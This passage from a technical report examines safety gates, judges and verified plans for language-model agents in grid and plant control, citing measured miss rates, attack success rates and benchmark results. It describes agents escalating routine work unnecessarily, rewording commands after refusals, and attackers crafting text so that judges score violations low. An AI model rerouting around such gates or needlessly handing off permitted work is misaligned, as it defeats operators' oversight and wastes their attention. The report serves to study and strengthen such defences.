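He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, go further and give the agent a checked plan before it acts. A language model drafts formal rules from the written policy, and people correct them. For each task, the model then writes a plan as a small flowchart of tool calls and conditions. A program verifier called Dafny checks three things:

- every call has valid inputs,
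- the plan cannot get stuck, and
- every path through it obeys the rules.

If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and up to eight chances to repair the plan. For example, a plan to cancel an airline booking might look up the reservation and check that it is less than 24 hours old, but not whether the customer has already flown part of it. Dafny rejects that plan before the agent executes any of it.

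The agent can still depart from the plan, so a gate checks each call before it runs. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the gate blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can also see the remaining steps of the plan. If verification never fully succeeds, the agent uses the best partial plan, and the gate still enforces every rule.

The 207 test tasks were airline and retail tasks from a newer version of τ-bench and file and document tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation. "Best other" is the best result from the model alone or with one of three other gates, including AgentSpec.

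| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best other | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

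Soteria had no violations in any run, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the test counted violations of the same rules that the gate enforces, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. When the researchers built the system up piece by piece on the airline tasks, adding the gate last raised safe completions from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini. Blocking therefore helped the agents finish, as it had with Agent-C.

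Soteria did reduce task completion on Toolathlon. Without a gate, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks, breaking a rule in more than half of them. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules.

Some of Soteria's advantage may come from luck or extra computation. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three chances to repair each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as AgentSpec with that model.

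A checked plan suits a switching sequence because dispatchers already work from written steps. However, Soteria relies on its tool descriptions being accurate, and it aborts the run if a result contradicts them. A clerk can finish an aborted airline booking later, but a grid may not be able to wait with only three of five switching steps complete. Each intermediate state in the plan therefore needs its own fallback.

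### When the decision goes to a person

Most designs, including Rafy's, can escalate a blocked action to a human operator. The operator can help only if there are few enough escalations to consider each one properly.

Suppose a gate checks 500 outage requests a night, roughly the number that California's agents analyse. If one request is unsafe and the gate wrongly refuses 3% of the rest, the operator receives about 16 refusals to review, of which 15 are harmless. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes more than two and a half hours. After a week of this, the operator has good reason to expect the next refusal to be another mistake, and may approve the unsafe request. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would make pilots switch the system off.

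Agents can add to the human workload by escalating unnecessarily. On Soteria's retail tasks, Opus without a gate made the required change in only 57% of the cases that called for one, and it transferred 23 tasks to a human. In one, it identified the customer, order and product but handed over the exchange instead of making it. A utility should count unnecessary referrals as errors because they take up attention that difficult cases need.

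The time available also limits what a person can do. If the system will leave its recoverable set after T minutes, then

time for the person ≤ T − detection time − checking time − time for the backup to act.

In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, GPT-5 nano and the twin would use two of the seven minutes before the fastest shutdown. If monitoring takes a minute to confirm the fault and the backup takes another to work, the operator has three minutes to read the case, understand it and choose. When that time runs out, the backup should act without waiting for a reply, because the operator may be unable to answer, as the F-16 student was.

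Automation bias remains a risk even when the operator has enough time. The message can reduce it by stating which limit is at risk, the source of each reading and what will happen if nobody acts. A prompt that contains only "Approve action?" gives the operator no basis for disagreeing. Showing the backup's action beside the agent's probably also helps, because the operator then has to compare two options.

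Handing over control also works only if the operator can still run the plant. According to CyberScoop, the joint guidance led by CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CyberScoop adds that many power and water utilities are already losing experienced workers to retirement. After years of automatic control at the ENEOS works, some operators may never have set the two valves by hand on a live plant.

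A utility that relies on its operators to take over when an agent's action is blocked should have them regularly run the process without the agent, and time how long they take to regain control. If they need ten minutes but have only three, the utility must either add an automatic backup or run the plant further from its limits.

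## Detection rates compared with safety guarantees

The gate's error rate affects both how many refusals an operator has to review and how many dangerous commands get past the gate. Vendors and researchers make three kinds of claim about that rate.

| Claim | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "The gate caught 99% of violations in tests" | A count of past cases | A mistake in the count or in the labels |
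| "The gate misses at most 5% of violations, with 95% confidence" | A sample, and the assumption that future violations resemble it | Far more than 5% missed among fresh violations of the same kind |
| "No released action breaks this rule, if these assumptions hold" | A proof | One released violation while the assumptions hold |

The first claim describes past results. It would still be true if the gate missed the next ten violations, so a utility cannot treat it as a forecast.

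A claim that a gate catches 95% of violations is a forecast about a rate, so a single miss does not contradict it. Twelve misses in 100 fresh violations would be strong evidence against it, because a gate with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 12 or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests. *Learn then Bet* (2026) makes this kind of claim for a monitor that learns from recorded agent runs. It proves limits on both missed failures and false alarms, and the Lean proof assistant has checked the proofs. That check covers only the derivation and cannot establish that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

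A single counterexample refutes the third claim. If the gate released a violation because an assumption was false, the theorem is still valid, but the utility now knows that it doesn't apply to its plant.

### Misses, false blocks and the trade-off between them

The *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that the gate allows, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Blocking every action reduces the miss rate to zero, and allowing every action does the same for the false-block rate, so a vendor who reports only one rate reveals very little about how well the gate works.

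Many gates use a *judge*, a learned model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule. Suppose the judge gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and the gate blocks anything at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Each threshold is a point on the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which plots the share of violations caught against the share of harmless actions blocked.

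Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a judge in everyday use. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a judge replaces the human who would otherwise approve its commands. A fast first stage, which errs towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Claude had actually attempted. A slower second stage rechecks the actions that the first stage flags. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true combined miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

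Ray uses a 1933 theorem by Neyman and Pearson to show the limit of such tuning. For any permitted miss rate, the best rule blocks the actions whose features are most typical of violations relative to acceptable actions. No rule that uses the same information can achieve a lower false-block rate, however many models it combines, so further improvement requires better information.

Ray also tested how much context can matter, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance. With the context included, a seven-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs, while a three-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. However, Anthropic found that its judge did worse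 on dangerous actions when its input included the agent's own messages and the tools' output.

A miss rate is also specific to the test set that produced it. The table gives results for Anthropic's judge, which changed somewhat between tests. The third and fourth rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the last from an outside study described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

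| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 prompts in which a dangerous command replaced the real one | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the judge | 7% |
| 142 actions from 128 scenarios in software operations | 81% |

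The outside study varied how much its agent's commands could affect and how risky the environment was. Another Claude model labelled the results, with human checks. It is one small study, but a utility's switching commands probably resemble its scenarios more than they resemble ordinary programming. The utility would have to measure its own rates before relying on any of these.

### One dangerous action in 10,000

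Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and one is dangerous. The gate blocks 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly block the dangerous action, but it will also block about 100 harmless ones. An operator who reviews a blocked action therefore has about a 1% chance of finding a dangerous one.

If π is the share of actions that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-block rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

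dπ / ( dπ + f(1 − π) ).

With these numbers, the share of alarms that are true is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.009999), or 0.98%. Raising detection from 99% to 100% barely changes this. To get one false alarm for each true one, the utility needs to cut its false-block rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Even the 0.4% false-block rate of Anthropic's two stages would produce about 40 false alarms for each true one.

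The same gate's refusals are much more likely to be correct during an attack. If one action in 100 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the gate blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so half of its refusals are correct. An operator used to false alarms may still dismiss its refusals.

False alarms are less disruptive when the agent can deal with them itself. When Claude Code has an action blocked, it is told to find a safer approach, so most false blocks lead to just one retry. It escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A grid agent could do the same when it has other safe options and time to try them.

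### Small miss rates over many steps

A gate that misses 5% of violations may seem good enough until an agent makes several. If the agent proposes 20 violating actions and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 64%. In general, for a miss rate β and H violating steps, it is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

Suppose each step of an agent's run independently has a 1% chance of being a violation, and a monitor catches 95% of violations. The chance that the monitor releases at least one violation is about 1% over 20 steps and about 63% over 2,000 steps.

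Taneja and Weber make the same point about letting an agent act unattended. Even with evidence that the agent fails on at most 0.5% of actions, it could still fail five times in 1,000 actions, and its chance of failing at least once could be as high as 99.3%.

Misses at different steps are often not independent. If an agent repeats one misleading request 20 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the judge catches all 20 or misses all 20, and the chance of a miss stays at 5%. An agent that rewords its request after each refusal gets closer to 20 separate chances. In either case, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step (the *union bound*). A utility can use this bound to keep the total chance to at most 5% over 20 steps by requiring a miss rate of at most 0.25% per step.

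Limiting the number of attempts also helps, though how much depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each stage. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only ten attempts. A gate that refuses a command but leaves the agent's earlier changes in place is nearer to the second case, so undoing those changes is worthwhile where it is safe.

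### What a clean test record supports

A gate that makes no mistakes in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 500 clean trials, the limit is about 0.6%. The 0.76% given earlier for Rafy's 500 trials is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%.

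*CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the confidence level and the tolerated failure rate are separate choices. The tolerated failure rate reflects how much risk the operator accepts, and the confidence level reflects how much doubt about the measurement remains. For example, 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% is a weak safety guarantee, and 46 trials without a failure are enough to support it.

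A short record of successes is weak evidence of safety. Taneja and Weber examine a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate of about 26%. The evidence is even weaker if the count restarts whenever a reviewer rejects a proposal, because the record then includes only proposals that a person has approved. Tests of network agents need more runs for the same reason. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) plans a few hundred for each condition meant to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

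A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the tester then needs about 4,700 trials in total to bring it back below 0.10%. If engineers fix the fault, they must restart the count because the software has changed.

Industrial safety engineers express such targets as *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four, each with a band of permitted failure rates. The next table lists these bands and how much failure-free operation is needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below each band's upper limit. The latter figures come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

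| SIL | Permitted failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

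A *demand* is an occasion when the safety function has to act. For a gate, that means a violating proposal, so harmless commands that it correctly releases do not count. The per-demand bands apply to functions that act no more than about once a year. A busy agent could easily propose violations more often than that, which would put its gate in the hourly columns.

A judge that misses 5% of violations would fall within the numerical range for SIL 1 for rare demands, and one that misses 17% would fall outside every band. The miss rate alone is not enough to establish a SIL, because a SIL applies to the whole safety function, including sensors and actuators, and the standard also covers how engineers develop the software.

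The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station shows how much testing such a target can require. Its computer-based protection system had to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands.

### When the calculation stops applying

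The calculation suited Sizewell B unusually well, for three reasons that do not apply to a gate for a language-model agent. The protection system resets after each reactor trip, so every test starts from the same state. Engineers can list the events that would require a trip and estimate how often each occurs. They can also recognise a failure easily, because the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down.

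**The tests must match real use.** Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in testing and in service to have identical distributions, not just similar ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode triggered by a rare combination of inputs. If that combination never occurs in the operating history but does occur at the new site, the software will fail there, however long it ran without failure before. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working when they switched on a GPS jammer.

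Agents make this condition very hard to meet. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users adapt to earlier answers, information sources change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the models. On a grid, maintenance and weather also change the network.

**The trials must be independent.** An outside evaluator attacked Claude Code in auto mode 720 times, and none of the attacks succeeded. The attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way. Counting each scenario once, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% on the attack success rate. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%.

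**The tester must recognise every failure.** If a tester notices only half of the gate's failures, the upper limit that a clean record puts on the gate's failure rate is twice as high. This is a serious problem when another language model grades the results.

A detection rate can support a safety guarantee only if nobody is choosing inputs to defeat the gate. A failure rate is an average over some mix of cases, but an attacker who finds one weakness can use it every time. An attacker can also behave normally until testing ends. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out such an attacker, and that a stricter test does not help unless monitoring continues and can withdraw the approval.

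More trials reduce the statistical uncertainty about results under the test conditions, but they don't solve any of these problems. The utility still has to show that those conditions apply to its own plant. The third edition of IEC 61508 will include new explanations and examples of when software counts as "proven in use", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the edition as expected in early 2027.

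### The conformal certificate

Testing a fixed gate gives an estimate of its miss rate. *Conformal calibration* works the other way round, starting from the miss rate that an operator will accept and finding a threshold to meet it. Ray's version has four steps:

1. Collect n violating actions of the kind the gate must stop, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a permitted miss rate τ. For a task of H steps with a total limit δ, use τ = δ/H, as in the union bound.
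3. Round (n + 1)τ down to a whole number k, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, block everything.
4. In service, block every action that scores at or above the threshold.

With 19 examples and a 5% target, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The gate then misses a new violation only if that violation scores lower than all 19. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of coming last. This argument works even for a bad judge, but a bad judge gives some violations very low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the gate block more harmless actions.

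The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the old and new violations carries no information. An attacker breaks it by writing violations to get low scores. When Ray changed the text that judges read without changing the underlying violation, eight of 11 judges missed significantly more violations.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of examples the utility might have collected. With 19 examples, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the resulting gate misses more than 5% of violations. If the utility sets the threshold at the lowest score, it needs 59 examples to be 95% confident that its particular gate misses no more than 5%. This follows from the same zero-failure calculation, now applied to violations, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

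Ray tested the method on 23 judges with 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo. Each trial used half of the data to set the threshold and the other half to test it. At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because each trial had too few malicious instructions to set the threshold. Half of 35 is at most 18, and with n = 18 and τ = 0.05, (n + 1)τ is 0.95, which rounds down to zero.

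On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge that distinguished safe calls from unsafe ones almost perfectly also blocked every call at a 5% target. At a 10% target, it missed 3.8% of violations and blocked 4% of harmless calls.

The results at looser targets on AgentDojo tell us more about the judges. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but with so little data the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%. The judges received only the text of each instruction, without the agent's earlier actions, so a gate with more context might do better.

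The main practical difficulty is collecting enough violations. To hold the total risk to 5% over 20 steps, the utility needs a per-step target of 0.25% and at least 399 examples before the method allows anything through. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole tasks, which avoids dividing the risk by the number of steps but requires the tasks to be exchangeable. A utility with a good safety record has few real violations. It can invent some, but the certificate then covers only violations like the invented ones.

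### Rerunning the agent with the gate switched on

All the rates so far are for a gate that scores a fixed list of actions. A live agent reacts to being blocked, so Ray also ran a small language-model agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. Two of the conditions used gates, one with a three-billion-parameter (3B) judge and the other with a seven-billion-parameter (7B) judge.

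| | No gate | 3B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 949 | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The 3B gate cut successful attacks by 91%, but a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also have prevented most of them. Its drawback is clearest in the 560 office-work episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the 3B gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate interfered much less, but its overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

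Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the other three settings and compared each one with and without the gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. A blocked agent may try another route that leads it into a different attack. Some of these cases may be random variation, though, since the number of successful attacks without any gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two rounds.

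Recordings of an agent running without a gate cannot show how much intervention it will need once a gate blocks its actions. Two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them, but respond differently to a refusal, with one stopping and the other proposing a new violation. Their ungated recordings are the same and the judge scores them equally well, yet the second agent needs more intervention to keep it safe. Only a run with the gate switched on can distinguish them. This is a reason to treat any result from replayed recordings as provisional, including *Tether*'s record of blocking every in-scope attack.

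### The case for judges

Proved rules alone are not enough for utilities, because many important requirements have no exact test. Theorem 1 in Ray's paper assumes correct answers to factual questions, but no formula can determine whether an email contains personal data, whether a note implies that a crew is still on site, or whether "clean up the old branches" authorises deleting a colleague's work. A rule that avoids such questions does not protect against the danger, and a keyword list that approximates the answers will miss some cases, at a rate its developers may never have measured.

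Judges can also do better than the people they replace. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of the approval prompts with a dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, but the judge's rate did not fall. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so an experienced dispatcher would probably be more careful. Still, a utility should compare a judge with its staff's measured performance rather than with perfect attention.

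Percentages can hide weaknesses in proofs. TwinGridShield, for example, had no unsafe releases when its line ratings were accurate, but had some when the ratings contained errors. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. A survey by Dantas and colleagues found that guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short horizons, so an agent could comply at every step and still fail the task, safely or unsafely. The verifier tax, if confirmed, is an example of this problem.

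Proved rules are still the better choice wherever an exact test exists. An engineer can look for a wrong line rating and correct it. A judge's weak points could lie anywhere in the range of text a person might write, and an attacker can search for them faster than the utility can collect examples. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and opening a power line is such a change.

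### Combining rules and judges

Ray recommends exact rules for everything a machine can check, such as spending limits and authentication, and a calibrated judge for everything else. For the tampered work order, the digital twin would check for overloads, a temporal rule would check that the permit system had approved this breaker, and a judge would read the order's free text for signs that its purpose did not match the command. The judge should be able to block or escalate a command but never to release one that a rule has blocked, so that the overload check still applies if an attacker deceives the judge.

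Anthropic's product has a similar structure. Fixed permission rules run before the judge, and the judge is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Exact rules could also check consent in a control room, where it can be recorded as an approval for a named breaker, so the judge would not have to infer it.

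The utility should make a separate claim for each part of the combined gate. For overloads, it can claim that no released command breaks the rule if the ratings, measurements and network model are right. For misleading text, it can claim only a miss rate on a stated set of examples. Combining the two into a single figure such as "99.5% safe" would hide which kind of failure to expect.

Adding a second judge helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. If two judges each miss 10% of violations, both miss the same violation only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if they always miss the same ones. If each also falsely blocks 3% of harmless actions and either can stop a command, together they block between 3% and 6% of harmless actions.

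Bishop and Povyakalo calculated the worst-case failure rate for software whose parts were tested separately. Suppose a dangerous command gets through only if two gates both fail, and each gate has passed 1,500 tests without a failure. Those tests support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on each gate's failure rate. If the gates fail independently, multiplying the limits gives 1 in 250,000. But different programs often fail on the same inputs, for example because their developers worked from the same faulty specification. Without assuming independence, the two sets of tests together support a limit of only 1 in 1,000, the same as 3,000 failure-free tests of a single gate.

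The statistics in this section also apply to the assumptions behind a proof. A violation of a proved rule can get through only if an assumption is false, so the chance of a violation getting through is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption is false. Some of those chances are much easier to measure than an agent's behaviour. If a utility with 9,517 lines checks the ratings of 3,000 chosen at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about ten of its lines are rated wrongly. It should still check the most heavily loaded lines individually, because an agent may operate them far more often than the others.

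## Testing the checked system before and during operation

Validation has to cover the agent, gate, plant and operators together, because a utility could prove its overload rule, measure its judge's miss rate and still have a system that fails. For example, the gate might meet its specification throughout and correctly refuse a command, but the agent rewords the command 30 times, the operator stops reading the messages, and the line overheats.

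A careful utility does this in stages. Each stage replaces something simulated with something real or gives the agent more authority. The conditions in the last column are sensible starting points, not requirements taken from a standard.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a hidden true state | Unsafe commands that the gate releases because its data or model is wrong | Errors that the simulator shares with the gate | No unsafe release in enough trials to support the required miss rate |
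| Fault injection | What happens when a sensor, record, network link or the gate itself fails | Faults that nobody thought of | After every injected fault, the plant stays within limits or the fallback takes over in time |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost replies, and commands that a controller interprets differently | The behaviour of the whole plant and its staff | The slowest measured response still leaves time for the fallback |
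| Adversarial testing | Ways for an attacker to get an unsafe command released | Attacks that the testers did not find | After repairs, a fresh team finds no serious new weakness |
| Shadow operation (the system records decisions but executes none) | False blocks and disagreements with operators, on live data | What the plant would have done, and how the agent reacts to refusals | Engineers can explain every disagreement over a period that includes peak load and major maintenance |
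| Limited authority | The real effects of commands, and how operators handle refusals | Rare emergencies, and actions outside the limits | An agreed number of actions without an unexplained near miss, and operators who can still take over in time |
| Wider authority | How many actions affect one another | Conditions that have not yet occurred | None, because monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs |

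### Hidden answers and hidden states

In the first stage, the simulator holds the true state of the grid, while the agent and gate get only the measurements and records that an operator would have. The study of the 123-bus feeder used this setup, so it could detect when a gate approved dangerous requests. Most benchmarks for grid agents, by contrast, hide only the correct answers.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the pairs of line failures that would overload a grid most. The test network has 46 branches and so 1,035 possible pairs. The agent may simulate only 80 of them before it submits the 20 it considers worst. An evaluator that the agent cannot query has simulated all 1,035. It gives full credit for a pair only if the log records that the agent simulated it, so a lucky guess cannot earn full credit.

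| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs submitted with evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: simulate pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 7.9% |
| Command-R 35B | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.3% |

These are averages over eight combinations of load and generation, and GPT-5.5's results varied widely between them. Command-R simulated 13.1% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads by adjusting generators, although the benchmark provided a tool for doing so. Newer models may well do better, but a utility should still include a simple rule in any such test, because here it beat every model.

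The benchmark also measures *false-safe* results, meaning dangerous pairs that the agent fails to report with evidence. In this pilot, 52 pairs count as dangerous and a report can hold only 20, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32 of them, or 62%. A utility that uses this measure should allow longer reports.

As in Rafy's main test, both sides use the same DC power-flow model, so the pilot tests how well an agent searches and documents its work but cannot detect an error in that model.

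A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, agents received a model of a solar plant that failed all eight quality tests. They could change only four controller settings and had five attempts. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the plant model in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In a second task, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the three worst and tested remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed these steps within their limits in every run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in 90% of runs, Haiku 4.5 in 70%, and a small Qwen model in none. The benchmark scores the accuracy of the ranking separately. Ten successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

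The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers many kinds of engineering decisions but scores them with short fixed checks instead of a grid simulator. This makes it quick to run but unsuitable as the first stage of testing here.

### One hard failure and no score

Average scores are a poor way to choose an agent for a plant, because good explanations can make up for a forbidden action. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, avoid this in their benchmark for industrial advice. Each recommendation becomes a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the agent's authority and the fallback. The record must then pass five checks:

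1. It is complete and refers to equipment and rules that exist.
2. Its evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state.
3. It addresses the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The agent's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action.
5. A simulation or rule predicts acceptable physical consequences over a fixed period.

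A record that fails any check gets no overall score and cannot appear in the ranking. Records that pass get a weighted average, with 15% each for evidence and hazard understanding, 20% for permission, 30% for consequences and 20% for usefulness. Without the hard checks, advice that was perfect except that the agent had no authority to give it could score 0.80 and rank above permitted advice that scored 0.75 on every criterion.

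The benchmark also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is bad or the agent lacks authority. In one distillation-column case, the agent has to escalate, and it fails the case if it makes a direct adjustment.

ADMITBench appeared in August 2026 with two plant profiles, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, and no results for any model. Misra and colleagues wrote both profiles, and the benchmark has no held-out cases, so a developer could tune an agent to the published ones. The benchmark's rule about hard failures is still useful, and a utility can apply it to its own test results by not averaging an unsafe release with anything else.

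### Faults and real hardware

Engineers next introduce faults on purpose. For the grid agent, they could enter a wrong line rating, freeze a meter, report an open breaker as closed, set a clock an hour slow, or stop the gate halfway through a check. They should also combine faults that share a cause. For example, one power failure could disable both the gate and the link to the backup controller.

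Engineers can also increase the size of a fault until something fails, instead of testing it at only one size. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this limit discovery. It is one of two methods in Stormbreaker, a testbed the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. A utility could apply this method to Rafy's gate by lowering the true line ratings one percent at a time and recording when the gate first releases an overload. The second method, configuration transfer, changes one or more components, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect.

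Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, a testbed for models that support energy operations and planning. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir in April. The July announcement of Stormbreaker describes these methods but gives no results, so it is not yet evidence of how well agents perform.

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect real controllers and relays to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The controllers receive simulated measurements and send back the signals they would send to a breaker. Unlike Vyas and Mercangöz's plant simulation, the grid simulation cannot pause while a digital twin finishes its calculation. The test can also expose mismatches between products, for example if a release token expires after five seconds but a substation controller takes six to act on it. Grid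 gates still lack much of the evidence that such tests provide. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* uses steady-state snapshots and names tests with real inverters as a next step.

### Attacks on a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) puts five agents, all using the same language model, in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. One is the senior operator with final authority, three run parts of the plant, and the fifth is a safety adviser. In each session, an attacker can send up to ten messages from outside and gets some feedback after each one. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines from the plant's state without relying on a language model to judge the outcome.

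The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against teams running four models. The attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% against GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B, and 12.1% against Gemma 4 26B. They also generated new attacks for two of the models, with and without ten optional safeguards.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
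| Replayed attacks | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| New attacks, all settings | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| New attacks, no optional safeguards | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| New attacks, all ten safeguards | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| All safeguards, normal starting conditions, no adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| The same with an adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Claude did better on the recordings than on the new attacks. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets have different mixes of plant conditions, but a utility should not clear a model for service just because old attacks fail against it.

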